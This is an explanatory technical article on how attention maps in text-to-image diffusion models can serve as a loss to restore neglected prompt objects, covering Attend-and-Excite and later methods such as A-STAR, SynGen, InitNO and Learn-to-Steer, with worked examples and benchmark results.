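# Attention maps as a loss signal: correcting neglected input and steering models through their internal representations

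## What are attention maps, and what does it mean for a model to neglect part of its prompt?

Text-to-image models turn a written prompt into a picture, but they sometimes neglect part of the prompt. For example, a request for "a cat and a frog" can produce a picture with a cat and no frog. The mechanism by which text influences the image also produces attention maps, which are arrays of weights that show how strongly each region of the picture draws on each word of the prompt. When an object is missing, its map often looks wrong while the picture is still forming. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) computes an error from these maps and uses it to correct the picture during generation.

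### From noise to image

Stable Diffusion, Imagen and FLUX are diffusion models, which means that they learn to remove noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the design behind Stable Diffusion. An encoder compresses a training picture into a smaller array of numbers, the latent. The training procedure adds random noise to the latent, and a neural network has to predict that noise from the noisy latent and the picture's caption. The training objective is

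L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here ε is the noise, z_t is the noisy latent at noise level t, τ(y) is the caption after a text encoder has turned it into vectors, and ε_θ is the network's prediction. E is the average over many pictures, captions and noise levels.

Generation starts from a latent of pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the latent and the sampling procedure removes part of it. Chefer and colleagues' Stable Diffusion setup repeats this 50 times, and the prompt enters the network again at every step. A decoder then expands the clean latent into pixels. Newer models keep this loop but differ in what the network predicts. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes Stable Diffusion 3, in which data and noise lie at the two ends of a straight line and the network predicts the direction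 of travel along it.

Early steps settle the broad layout and late steps fill in detail. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) measured when FLUX.1-dev settles whether an object will appear. At any step, one can extrapolate from the noisy latent to estimate the finished image. They used automatic labelers to check each estimate for the objects in the prompt, then compared the labels with those for the final image. The labels agreed only 41% of the time in the early steps, mostly because objects that would appear later were not there yet, and 96.5% of the time in the intermediate steps. A correction meant to bring back a missing object therefore has to come well before the end.

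### How a patch draws on a word

Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it the form that nearly all current models use. Each position that receives information has a query, a list of numbers that the network computes from that position's current state. Each position that supplies information has a key, which the network compares with the query, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. In the cross-attention layers of an image generator, patches of the latent supply the queries and prompt tokens supply the keys and values. If one stacks the queries into a matrix Q, the keys into K and the values into V, the layer computes

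A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), output = AV

where d is the length of a query. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides them by their sum, so that every row becomes a set of positive weights adding up to 1.

In an invented example with d = 4, one patch attends to the three tokens "cat", "and" and "frog". The patch has the query (2, 1, 0, 1). The keys are (1, 1, 0, 1) for "cat", (0, 1, 2, 1) for "and" and (−1, 1, 0, 1) for "frog". Multiplying the query by each key, entry by entry, and summing gives 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are (10, 0) for "cat", (2, 2) for "and" and (0, 10) for "frog", the patch receives about (7.1, 1.4), most of which comes from "cat".

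The division by √d matters for anyone who wants to adjust attention by gradient. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into regions where its gradients are extremely small. Scaling the scores down counteracts this.

Now add three more patches, again with invented numbers, so that the picture is a grid of two by two:

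| Patch | cat | and | frog | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1 |
| top right | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 1 |
| bottom left | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 1 |
| bottom right | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 1 |

Each row shows where one patch gets its information. Arranging a column back into the grid of patches gives one token's attention map. The map for "cat" is bright at the top, and the map for "frog" is dim everywhere.

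Real maps are larger, and a model produces many of them. Each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values, and a network has many layers. Chefer and colleagues averaged the maps over all heads and layers that work on a 16 × 16 grid, which gave them one map of 256 weights per token at each step. Anyone who shows a single attention map for a word has made a similar choice. In *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, Xiao and Legrady (2026) recorded the maps of Stable Diffusion 1.5 step by step. They warn against reading them as object masks or as a complete account of the mechanism.

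The maps affect the picture a model generates. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) showed this on Imagen by copying maps from one generation into another. Changing the prompt from "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" normally gives a cake of quite different shape, even from the same starting noise. With the lemon cake's maps copied in, the new cake kept the old layout. Copying the maps at every step could override the new word altogether. In one case, the prompt changed from a bicycle to a car, but the model still drew a bicycle. Multiplying a word's map by a constant strengthened or weakened that word's effect, such as the amount of snow on a mountain. Cross-attention thus governs where things go in the picture. Whether the maps also explain what a model is using is a separate dispute.

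### The U-Net and the diffusion transformer

The denoising network in the original Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, which shrinks its grid of image features in stages and then enlarges it again. The prompt affects these features only through the cross-attention layers, which use the text encoder's vectors to update each image patch but don't change the vectors themselves.

A diffusion transformer keeps the image as a sequence of patches throughout. Some, such as PixArt, kept separate cross-attention layers. Esser and colleagues instead put text tokens and image patches into one sequence and let every token attend to every other. The two kinds of token still have separate weights, but information flows both ways, so the representation of "frog" changes as the image takes shape. According to *TIDE* (2026), most current leading models use this joint attention.

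In *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2025) divided the attention matrix of these models into four blocks, according to whether the query and key belong to text or image. In the medium version of Stable Diffusion 3, the sequence has 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens. The block with image queries and text keys corresponds to the cross-attention map in U-Net models such as SDXL. Shin and colleagues found that this block matches words to regions of the image better than SDXL's maps do, though it is noisier in larger models.

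The way attention weights are normalized matters for neglect. In a U-Net's cross-attention layer, each patch's weights add up to 1 over the text tokens, but in joint attention they add up to 1 over text and image together. Nearly all of a patch's weight can therefore go to other patches, leaving very little for the whole prompt.

### What neglect is

Chefer and colleagues call it "catastrophic neglect" when one or more subjects of the prompt are missing from the picture. In their example with the cat and the frog, Stable Diffusion drew only the cat. The map for "cat" was brightest over the cat, while the map for "frog" was bright in regions unrelated to a frog. A softmax weight is never exactly zero, so even a neglected token's map has a brightest patch, and a plot that stretches the contrast will show a pattern whether or not the object is in the picture.

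The table above shows why this can happen. The softmax makes each row sum to 1 but doesn't constrain the columns. Each patch must therefore distribute its full weight over the tokens, but no token is guaranteed a minimum share. All four patches can favor "cat" and "and" without any error in the computation. In real prompts, weight can also go to a marker that the text encoder puts at the start of every prompt. Chefer and colleagues observed that Stable Diffusion consistently gives this marker a high weight. The training objective doesn't prevent neglect either. It compares predicted noise with true noise and has no term for unused words, so training improves the use of a word only as far as this helps the prediction.

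Newer architectures still have this problem. Baek and colleagues tested FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts that name between two and six objects. FLUX scored 0.81 with two objects, 0.63 with three and 0.18 with six. Stable Diffusion 3.5 fell from 0.82 with two to 0.24 with six. If the score is the share of pictures that contain every object, FLUX's score with two objects is what we would expect if each object independently had a 90% chance of appearing. At that rate, the score with six objects would be 0.53, about three times the measured 0.18. Each object therefore seems less likely to appear when the prompt names more of them, as we would expect if objects compete for the same patches, though the scores alone cannot show that attention is the cause.

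Neglect is different from a failure of attribute binding, which means attaching each property in the prompt to the right subject. Binding fails when the model attaches a property to the wrong subject or to none. Given "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", a picture with only a bowl shows neglect, while a picture with a blue bowl and a yellow cat has both subjects but swaps their colors. The cat can be the wrong color even when the attention map for "cat" is in the right place.

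Still, the two failures are linked through the text encoder, which mixes information between neighboring words before the image network receives it. The vector for "cat" in this prompt therefore already contains some information from "blue". Chefer and colleagues say this is why a method that restores the cat can also improve its color, even without a loss term for color. The failures are also hard to measure separately, since a cat missing from the image can't have the right color. *SANEval* (2026), a benchmark that sorts attribute scores by the number of objects in the prompt, reports that GPT Image 1's color score falls from 0.62 with one object to 0.45 with more than ten, and Imagen 4.0's falls from 0.60 to 0.34. Imagen 4.0's shape score falls from 0.36 to 0.10.

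### Attention maps and relevance maps

An attention map consists of weights that the model computes and uses to produce its output, so a researcher only has to save them. A researcher calculates a relevance map afterward to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a particular result.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, gave a widely applicable recipe. First choose an output y, for example a classifier's score for "frog". Then, for every attention weight, compute how much y would change if that weight changed slightly, and multiply the result by the weight itself. Set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

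Ā = mean over heads of (∂y/∂A ⊙ A)⁺

The sign ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, and the plus sign means that only positive values are kept. The last stage accumulates these matrices over the layers. In a model with a single sequence of tokens, the relevance matrix R starts as the identity, which means that each token is relevant only to itself. Each layer then adds Ā·R to R, so that R also accounts for information that reached a token indirectly.

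Raw attention maps and relevance maps can disagree. Suppose changing an attention weight of 0.67 has no effect on y, while the derivative of y with respect to another weight, of 0.09, is 5. The first weight contributes nothing to the relevance map and the second contributes 0.45. Attention weights reflect only the match between queries and keys, not what the values contain or what the rest of the network does with them, which is why Chefer, Gur and Wolf did not take the raw maps as explanations. Their relevance maps, however, are defined only relative to a chosen output. A classifier has obvious candidates, but a denoising network outputs an array of numbers, so someone has to decide which quantity to compute relevance for.

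### Losses, gradients and what they can change

A loss is a number that measures how far a result is from what someone wants, and smaller is better. The gradient of a loss lists, for each number one is free to adjust, how fast the loss rises when that number rises. Gradient descent moves all of them a small distance the other way:

x ← x − α∇L

with α for the size of the step. Since a neural network is a chain of differentiable operations, software can carry the gradient back from the loss to anything earlier in the chain.

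In the toy example, suppose the loss falls as the patch's weight on "frog" rises from its current value of 0.09. Raising the score for "frog" from 0 to 1 before the softmax would increase that weight to 0.21 and reduce the weights on the other two tokens. The derivative of a softmax weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), which is 0.08 here but only 0.001 for a weight of 0.001. The gradient through the softmax therefore shrinks as the patch's weight on a token approaches zero.

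The same gradient can be used to update an image's latent, vectors in the prompt, or the network's weights. Attend-and-Excite updates the latent of a single image between two denoising steps and leaves the network unchanged. The next image starts from fresh noise, so the correction doesn't carry over. Updating vectors that take the place of a word in the prompt has let researchers teach a fixed generator a new "word" from a handful of pictures, and the learned vector can be reused in later prompts. Ordinary training updates the network's weights, using the objective of Rombach and colleagues. A change to the weights persists and can affect every later picture, including those for prompts that the model already handled well.

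## How does an attention map become a loss that restores a missing object?

Attend-and-Excite aims for at least one image patch to attend strongly to the token of each subject in the prompt. The softmax alone doesn't guarantee this. During the early denoising steps, Chefer and colleagues measure how far the most neglected subject is from meeting this condition and adjust the latent to bring it closer. They call this type of intervention "generative semantic nursing".

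### From many maps to one number

The user first chooses which tokens count as subjects. In the version of Chefer and colleagues' method included in Diffusers, a software library for image generators, a helper function lists each token with its position. In "a cat and a frog", "cat" is at position 2 and "frog" is at position 5, counting from a start marker at position 0, so the user passes the list 2, 5. A program that labels parts of speech could pick out the nouns instead, and the user can add words for the setting, such as "kitchen".

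When the text encoder splits a word into pieces, one piece usually gets most of the attention, and the user has to find out which by looking at the maps for a simple prompt. For example, "sombrero" becomes "som" and "brero", and the maps for "an image of a sombrero" show that "brero" gets most of the attention.

The network then runs once on the current latent and the prompt, only to produce attention maps. Averaging these maps as described earlier gives one 16 × 16 map per token, where A_s(i) is the weight for token s at patch i.

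The method then drops the start marker, which takes up much of the weight but says nothing about the subjects, and applies a second softmax to the weights that remain:

P_s(i) = exp(100 · A_s(i)) / Σ_j exp(100 · A_j(i))

The factor of 100 is in Chefer and colleagues' released code but not in their paper, and the method could not work as described without it. Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads every prompt to 77 positions, and the code keeps 75 of them. Without the factor, a patch with all of its attention on "frog" would have a P of e/(e + 74), or about 0.035, which is below the method's lowest target.

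The factor also changes what P measures. If one token's raw attention is 0.01 higher than another's, its P value is e times as large, or about 2.7 times. A token can therefore have a high P value even if its raw attention is small, as long as the other words receive less. Suppose a patch gives 94% of its attention to the start marker, 6% to "frog" and nothing to any other position. "Frog" then has a P value of e⁶/(e⁶ + 74), or about 0.85.

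Next, a small Gaussian filter replaces each value in a subject's map with a weighted average of itself and its immediate neighbors, so that a lone bright patch counts for less than a bright area. The method takes the highest value in each smoothed map, which is that subject's peak, and computes the loss

L = max over subjects s of (1 − peak_s)

Suppose the prompt is "a lion with a crown" and the peaks are 0.7 for "lion" and 0.2 for "crown". The two terms are 0.3 and 0.8, so L = 0.8. A small change in the lion's peak would leave L at 0.8, so the gradient update targets only the crown's peak. The lion's peak may fall as the crown's rises, and if it falls below the crown's, the next update will target the lion's peak instead.

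Sueyoshi and Matsubara (2023) point out in *Predicated Diffusion* that the formula corresponds to the statement "there is a lion and there is a crown" in fuzzy logic, where statements can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. The degree to which "there is a crown" is true is the maximum of the crown's attention map over all patches. A statement joined by "and" is only as true as its weaker half, so in the example the whole statement is true to degree 0.2, and the loss is the remaining 0.8.

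The loss also separates the subjects somewhat, though it has no term for this. At each patch, the P values of all tokens add up to 1, and smoothing preserves that total, so two subjects can't both reach 0.8 at the same patch. They can still peak at neighboring patches, and the image could then contain an animal that is half lion and half something else.

### The update and its schedule

Once L is known, the method moves the latent z against the gradient:

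z′ = z − α∇L

The network then runs again on z′, and ordinary denoising continues from there.

The step size α starts at 20. Chefer and colleagues describe a linear decay to 10, but their code multiplies 20 by the square root of a factor that falls from 1 to 0.5 over all 50 steps. The updates stop before the 50 steps end, when α is still about 17.4.

The method updates the latent only in the first 25 of the 50 denoising steps, because the layout is largely settled by then. Continuing the updates to the last step did not change the content of the pictures much, but it introduced artifacts.

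One update per step is often not enough for a badly neglected subject. The method therefore checks whether each subject's peak attention has reached a threshold of 0.05 at step 0, 0.5 at step 10 and 0.8 at step 20. If any subject is below the threshold, the method repeatedly runs the network, computes the loss and updates the latent until every subject reaches it or 20 updates have been made. It then makes the ordinary update for that step.

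In the example, "crown", with a peak of 0.2, would fail the check at step 10, and the method would keep raising its peak until it reached 0.5. "Lion", with a peak of 0.7, would pass. At step 20 both words would need 0.8, so the peak for "lion" would have to rise too.

So an image can receive up to 85 updates, including 60 from the three checks. The cap of 20 is meant to keep the latent close to those the network learned to denoise. The repeated updates seem to matter. When Chefer and colleagues left them out, a crown named in the prompt was missing from all the pictures they show for that prompt. This was a comparison by eye over three random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting noise.

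Each update adds time because it needs an extra run of the network and a backward pass through it. On an Nvidia A100 processor, Stable Diffusion took about 5.6 seconds per image. Attend-and-Excite took 9.7 seconds when no subject failed a check and about 15.4 seconds when the repeated updates were necessary. Lower numerical precision reduced these two times to 6.6 and 11.8 seconds.

Part of the extra computation comes from the implementation. The released code still does its extra run of the network in the last 25 steps, although it no longer updates the latent there. It also runs the network two more times in each round of the repeated updates and never uses the results.

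### What the gradient changes

To see what an update does, take one attention head and one patch with query q. Each token j has a key k_j and a score q·k_j/√d. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights A_j, and A_s is the weight for the subject s.

Raising the subject's own score increases A_s at the rate A_s(1 − A_s). Raising the score of another token j reduces A_s at the rate A_s A_j. Each score in turn changes with the query at the rate k_j/√d. Adding up these effects over all tokens gives

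∂A_s/∂q = A_s (k_s − Σ_j A_j k_j) / √d

The sum inside the brackets is the average key, with each token's key weighted by the attention the token currently gets. To increase the attention on "frog", the patch's query should therefore move toward the key for "frog" and away from that average.

The patch from the earlier example had the query (2, 1, 0, 1) and gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to "cat", "and" and "frog". Its average key is about (0.58, 1, 0.49, 1), and the key for "frog" is (−1, 1, 0, 1). Subtracting the average key from the "frog" key gives (−1.58, 0, −0.49, 0). Multiplying by 0.09 and dividing by √4 gives the gradient, about (−0.071, 0, −0.022, 0). The second and fourth entries are zero because all three keys have the same values there, so changing those entries of the query doesn't affect the weights. Adding ten times the gradient to the query raises the weight on "frog"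 from 0.09 to 0.16 and lowers the weight on "cat" from 0.67 to 0.59.

Attend-and-Excite updates the latent rather than the query, so the gradient has to pass back through the earlier layers of the U-Net. Those layers mix information from different parts of the picture, so an update can change the latent well beyond the patch where attention to the subject peaks. The actual loss also averages over many heads and layers, each of which contributes its own version of the formula, so the update is a compromise among them.

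The keys stay the same, since changing the latent affects neither the text encoder's vectors nor the network's weights. Only the image queries change, so the method searches for a latent in which some patch attends strongly to the key for "frog".

Two difficulties follow from the formula, though Chefer and colleagues don't make either claim. The first is the shrinking gradient mentioned earlier. The factor A_s makes the signal weakest where the neglect is worst. The same is true of the second softmax, because P changes with A_s at the rate 100·P(1 − P), which is 25 at P = 0.5 but only about 1 at P = 0.01. Taking each subject's peak helps a little, because it selects the patch where the token's attention is already highest, and repeated updates can make up for small steps.

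The other difficulty is that two subjects can have similar keys. If "dog" and "cat" have nearly the same key and a patch attends mostly to "cat", the average key is already close to the key for "dog". The difference in the brackets is then close to zero, and changing the latent can't make the two keys less similar.

This seems to happen in practice. In *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024) traced some of Stable Diffusion's neglect to the way its text encoder mixes words. Each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so in "a cat and a dog" the mixing makes "dog" more like "cat", and the two words' attention maps become more alike.

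They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 400 prompts that each named two animals. Of these pictures, 46% showed only the first animal and 20% showed only the second. When they swapped the order of the names, the preference switched to the other animal.

However, correcting the text alone did not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues replaced the second animal's vector with one from a prompt that named only that animal. This made the two animals more equal, but the share of pictures showing both fell from 12.25% to 7%.

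They also hid the vectors of all five words in the prompt, leaving only the special markers and the padding. Even so, 96% of the pictures showed at least one of the two animals. A frog can therefore appear in the picture through vectors other than the one for "frog", although the loss uses only that word's map for the frog.

### Why strengthening the existing map does little

Prompt-to-Prompt re-weights one token's attention map by multiplying it by a constant c between −2 and 2. This takes much less computation than using the map as a loss, because it needs no gradient. One might expect a large enough c to restore a neglected frog.

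Chefer and colleagues argue that multiplying the values in a missing object's attention map won't restore the object, because multiplication doesn't change the map's pattern. Making the map brighter strengthens an object that is already present, because its map has a bright region in the right place, but a missing object's map has no such region.

In the earlier grid of four patches, the weights on "frog" were 0.09, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.11. Doubling them gives 0.18, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.22, but the peak stays at the same patch, and at every patch some other word still has more weight than "frog". Changing the latent makes the network recompute the queries, which can move weight from "cat" to "frog" and shift the peak to another patch. The updates can be repeated until "frog" has the most weight at some patch.

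The researchers tested re-weighting on 20 prompts from each of three groups: two animals, an animal and an object, or two objects. They had another model caption the pictures and measured how similar the captions were to the prompts. Re-weighting scored 0.771 for the animal pairs, 0.809 for the mixed pairs and 0.782 for the object pairs. Attend-and-Excite scored 0.803, 0.833 and 0.810.

Plain Stable Diffusion was run only on the full set of prompts, where it scored 0.767, 0.793 and 0.765. Attend-and-Excite's scores on the full set differ from those on the 20-prompt samples by no more than 0.003, so the samples were probably about as hard as the full set. By this rough comparison, re-weighting seems to have closed about a tenth of the gap between plain Stable Diffusion and Attend-and-Excite for pairs of animals, and about two fifths for the groups that include objects.

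### The test on Stable Diffusion 1.4

The full test in 2023 used 276 prompts built from 12 animals, 12 objects and 11 colors. Of these, 66 had two animals, 66 had two colored objects and 144 had an animal and a colored object. Chefer and colleagues generated 64 pictures per prompt with each method, using the same 64 seeds across methods.

The baselines were plain Stable Diffusion and two earlier methods. Composable Diffusion predicts noise separately for each part of the prompt and adds up the predictions. StructureDiffusion feeds phrases to the text encoder separately to emphasize each one.

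The main score used CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into vectors in the same space, so that their similarity can be measured. Comparing a picture with the whole prompt can hide a missing object, since a picture of only a cat also matches "a cat and a dog" quite well. The researchers therefore compared each picture with "a cat" and "a dog" separately and kept the lower similarity. On this minimum-object similarity, Attend-and-Excite beat Stable Diffusion and StructureDiffusion by at least 7% in every group.

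They also captioned every picture with BLIP and used CLIP to compare each caption with the prompt. Finally, 65 people were shown a set of four pictures from each method, for 10 prompts per group, and chose the set that best matched the prompt.

| Result in 2023 | Two animals | Animal and object | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption similarity, Stable Diffusion | 0.767 | 0.793 | 0.765 |
| Caption similarity, Attend-and-Excite | 0.806 | 0.830 | 0.811 |
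| Share of votes, Stable Diffusion | 2.32% | 13.92% | 5.71% |
| Share of votes, Attend-and-Excite | 90.70% | 77.64% | 77.16% |
| Similarity to the better-drawn subject, Stable Diffusion | 0.287 | 0.305 | 0.319 |
| Similarity to the better-drawn subject, Attend-and-Excite | 0.279 | 0.297 | 0.312 |

Even on its least favorable prompt, Attend-and-Excite won 59.09% of the vote. It also did better on a set of 40 prompts that were more complicated, some with three or more subjects. On these, the similarity between the picture and the whole prompt rose from 0.338 to 0.351, though this score is the least sensitive to neglect.

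Pushing the model to draw a missing subject could harm the one that was already there. In the last two rows of the table, similarity to the better-drawn subject fell by between 2% and 3%. Chefer and colleagues expected a small drop because a picture with only a cat matches the text "a cat" slightly better than a picture with a cat and a dog does. This may fully explain the drop, but the averages don't rule out some damage to the original subject. A better check would use only pictures in which Stable Diffusion had already drawn both subjects.

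### What these scores can miss

CLIP treats a text somewhat like a bag of words. Its score depends on whether "cat" and "dog" match something in the picture, but much less on how they fit together. A single animal with a cat's body and a dog's face can therefore score well on both "a cat" and "a dog", so taking the lower of the two scores doesn't detect the mistake.

Composable Diffusion often produced such mixtures, and its results show that minimum-object similarity can be misleading. In some groups, its score on this measure was the closest to Attend-and-Excite's. For animal pairs, however, it had the lowest caption similarity, at 0.692, and received no votes.

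Chen and colleagues found that 20.25% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 contained a mixture, while 12.25% properly showed both animals. The remaining 67.5% were missing at least one animal. The team counted them with an object detector, a model that locates a named object and draws a box around it. They classed a picture as a mixture when the boxes for two different animals overlapped by more than 90%. The detector agreed with people's labels on 81% of 400 pictures.

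CLIP is still of some use. In *GenEval* (2023), another benchmark built on an object detector, CLIP's verdicts agreed with those of human annotators 80% of the time. On 860 pictures where all five annotators gave the same answer, CLIP agreed with them on 87% and the detector on 91%. The detector's advantage was largest for counting, at 22 percentage points. The CLIP figures are for the best of several candidate models, and Chefer's team used a smaller one.

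Researchers have since moved toward scores that account for how the words in a prompt combine. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) attributes the limits of several related scores, including some trained further on human ratings, to bag-of-words encodings. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) proposes VQAScore, the probability that a question-answering model assigns to "yes" when asked "Does this figure show …?" about the prompt. VQAScore agreed with human judgments significantly better than CLIP did. CLIP is still used alongside such scores. For example, *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards* (2026) reports it with VQAScore and a third measure because CLIP often misses fine-grained errors.

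The 2023 user study is the strongest evidence for Attend-and-Excite, since people can see that a cat with a dog's face isn't two animals. But the study measured preference, and a respondent could choose a set of four pictures because one of them had both subjects while the rival sets had none. Winning 90.70% of the votes therefore doesn't mean that 90.70% of the pictures were right. I conclude from the results that the method clearly improved on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but I can't tell how often it restored a missing object, because Chefer and colleagues did not report how often both subjects appeared.

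### Limits that the researchers acknowledged

Attend-and-Excite can only produce what the generator is able to draw. If a prompt is unlike the model's training text, the updates may push the latent outside the range the network can handle, and the image may then fail to match the prompt. Chefer and colleagues include "a dog and a bear" among their examples of failure, so this can happen with ordinary prompts too.

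Li, Mo and colleagues (*Grounded Compositional and Diverse Text-to-3D with Pretrained Multi-View Diffusion Model*, 2024) had the same concern when they adapted the loss to a model that draws an object from four sides at once. Averaging a subject's maps over the four views and correcting them together worked better than correcting each view separately.

The method may also produce less realistic pictures when a prompt combines things that rarely occur together. For "an elephant with a sombrero", it may include both, but the picture may look like a painting. Training on real photographs provides little information about how such a scene would look.

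Relations such as "riding on", "in front of" and "beneath" also remain difficult. The loss has no term for them. If the user marks "cat" and "dog" as the subjects, any arrangement with one strong attention peak for each animal satisfies the loss, whether the prompt is "a cat riding on a dog" or "a dog riding on a cat". The loss also doesn't distinguish "cats" from "cat", since a single peak satisfies it for both. The researchers did not try negation, but they suggested that the loss could favor low attention on the unwanted subject when a prompt contains "not".

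## What else can such losses correct, and do they still help newer image models?

The Attend-and-Excite loss uses only one property of the attention maps, the peak for each subject. Researchers have since written losses for other properties, such as how much two maps overlap, whether an adjective's map matches its noun's, and where one object lies relative to another. Most of these methods keep the same update, a gradient step on the latent during denoising, and change only the loss.

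### Maps that overlap or fade

The attention maps for two subjects can each have a strong peak and still overlap. In *A-STAR*, Agarwal, Karanam and colleagues (2023) generated pictures of "a cat and a dog" with Stable Diffusion, and one of the animals was missing for more than 80% of the seeds. When a prompt named a bear and a turtle, the two maps were bright in the same places and the picture contained only the bear.

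They also noticed that attention maps can fade during generation. In a prompt with a dog, a beach and an umbrella, all three maps were bright in the first steps, but by the last step the umbrella's map was nearly empty, and the picture had no umbrella.

Their method has a loss for each problem. For two subjects m and n, the overlap loss is

L_seg = Σ_i min(A_m(i), A_n(i)) / Σ_i (A_m(i) + A_n(i))

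where i runs over the patches. With more than two subjects, the method adds up the losses for all pairs. Suppose that on a grid of four patches the bear's map is (1, 0.8, 0.2, 0) and the turtle's is (0.8, 1, 0, 0.2). The smaller values sum to 1.6 and all the values sum to 4, so the loss is 0.4. If the turtle's map changes to (0, 0.2, 0.8, 1), the loss falls to 0.1.

The loss against fading compares each subject's map with its own map from the previous denoising step. The method draws a box around the brightest region of the earlier map and sets every patch inside to 1 and every patch outside to 0. With B_m for this mask, the loss is

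L_ret = Σ_m (1 − Σ_i min(A_m(i), B_m(i)) / Σ_i (A_m(i) + B_m(i)))

The update uses the sum of the two losses and continues through the last step, whereas Attend-and-Excite stops halfway.

Each loss partly makes up for a weakness in the other. The overlap loss alone doesn't require both subjects to appear, because an empty map overlaps with nothing. Scaling the maps to between 0 and 1, as Agarwal and colleagues do, helps only if each map is scaled separately. The loss against fading keeps a map where it was, even if that was the wrong place.

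Using both losses together worked better than using either alone. For pairs of animals, caption similarity was 0.76 with plain Stable Diffusion, 0.78 with the fading loss alone, 0.79 with the overlap loss alone, and 0.82 with both. Attend-and-Excite scored 0.80.

In a survey of 26 people, A-STAR won 94.8% of the votes for animal pairs and Attend-and-Excite won 3.0%. Respondents chose only their favorite of three sets, so a method that is slightly better on every prompt can win nearly all the votes. This may be why the difference looks much larger than the caption scores suggest. The survey also had only five prompts per group.

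### Attaching adjectives to nouns

For attribute binding, some maps should overlap. In "a black car and a white clock", the maps for "white" and "clock" should cover the same region, while the maps for "car" and "clock" should not. SynGen, which Rassin and colleagues published in 2023, turns this into a loss. A grammar parser finds each noun and its modifiers. In outline, the loss is

L = Σ distance(maps of bound words) − Σ distance(maps of unrelated words)

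so it falls when "white" moves onto the clock and away from the car. The method depends on the parser finding a modifier. For "an elephant with a bow" there is none, and SynGen's picture is identical to Stable Diffusion's.

Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu (2024) did without the parser in *Text Embedding is Not All You Need*. They found that in the text encoder's attention layers, "clock" attends more to its adjective "white" than to unrelated words. But the vectors that the encoder passes to the image network hardly reflect this. An adjective's vector is no closer to its noun's than the vectors of two unrelated nouns are to each other. They suspect that the cause is the start marker, which gets about 20 times as much attention as the other tokens and leaves the related words little influence.

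The vectors matter because they determine the keys. Under some simplifying assumptions, Kim and colleagues derive the similarity between the maps of two tokens i and j from their vectors:

cos(A_i, A_j) ≈ exp(−½ (k_i − k_j)ᵀ M (k_i − k_j))

Here M is a matrix that depends on the image queries and the layer's weights. The similarity approaches 1 as the two vectors get closer. This fits Chen and colleagues' observation that "cat" and "dog" get similar maps when the text encoder makes their vectors similar.

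The method averages the text encoder's attention over layers and heads, removes the special markers and rescales each row to sum to 1. This gives a table T of how much each word draws on each earlier word. A second table, S, holds the similarities between the words' cross-attention maps, also rescaled by row. The loss is the difference between them,

L = Σ_{j<i} (i/s) · |T_ij⁴ − S_ij|

for a prompt of s tokens. The fourth power suppresses weak links. A value of 0.8 becomes 0.41, while 0.1 becomes 0.0001, so the loss pushes the maps of weakly related words apart.

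Kim and colleagues had a vision-language model answer questions about images generated from 4,000 varied prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.79, SynGen 0.80 and the new method 0.83. The new method also improved counting and activities, where SynGen did not help. On Chefer and colleagues' prompts with two colored objects, however, the new method scored 0.80 for caption similarity and Attend-and-Excite scored 0.81. On prompts with an animal and an object, the new method scored 0.85 and Attend-and-Excite 0.83. Kim and colleagues left out the prompts with two animals because those prompts have little grammatical structure, so the comparison omits a group in which neglect is common and similar keys are a likely cause.

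### Changing only the starting noise

The same prompt can fail with one seed and succeed with another, so some of the problem must lie in the starting noise. InitNO, which Guo and colleagues published in 2024, applies attention losses to that noise alone:

z_T ← z_T − α∇L(A(z_T))

Here z_T is the latent before the first denoising step. Denoising then runs without further corrections. As in Attend-and-Excite, the losses address missing subjects and attribute binding.

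*Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (Yiflach, Atzmon and Chechik, 2025) tested InitNO on a task it wasn't designed for, placing one object to the left of, to the right of, above or below another. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, InitNO raised the share of correct pictures from 5% to 12%. A method that corrects neglect can help a little here, because the position can only be right if both objects are in the picture.

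### Learning a loss for spatial relations

Writing a spatial loss requires deciding how "left of" should look in the attention maps. One option is to compare the centers of the two objects' maps. In their method, Learn-to-Steer, Yiflach and colleagues instead trained a classifier to recognize the relation from the maps and used the classifier's error as the loss.

The classifier takes the maps of both objects from all layers and heads, along with the current denoising step. A small transformer combines each object's maps into one, and another transformer compares the two combined maps. The output is a probability for each relation. If r is the relation in the prompt, the loss is the cross-entropy

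L = −log p(r)

For a prompt describing a dog to the left of a teddy bear, the loss is 1.61 if the classifier gives "left of" a probability of 0.2, and 0.22 if the probability is 0.8. The gradient passes back through the classifier and the attention maps to the latent, which the method updates during the first half of the denoising steps. In FLUX.1-schnell, which needs very few steps, the method changes only the starting noise.

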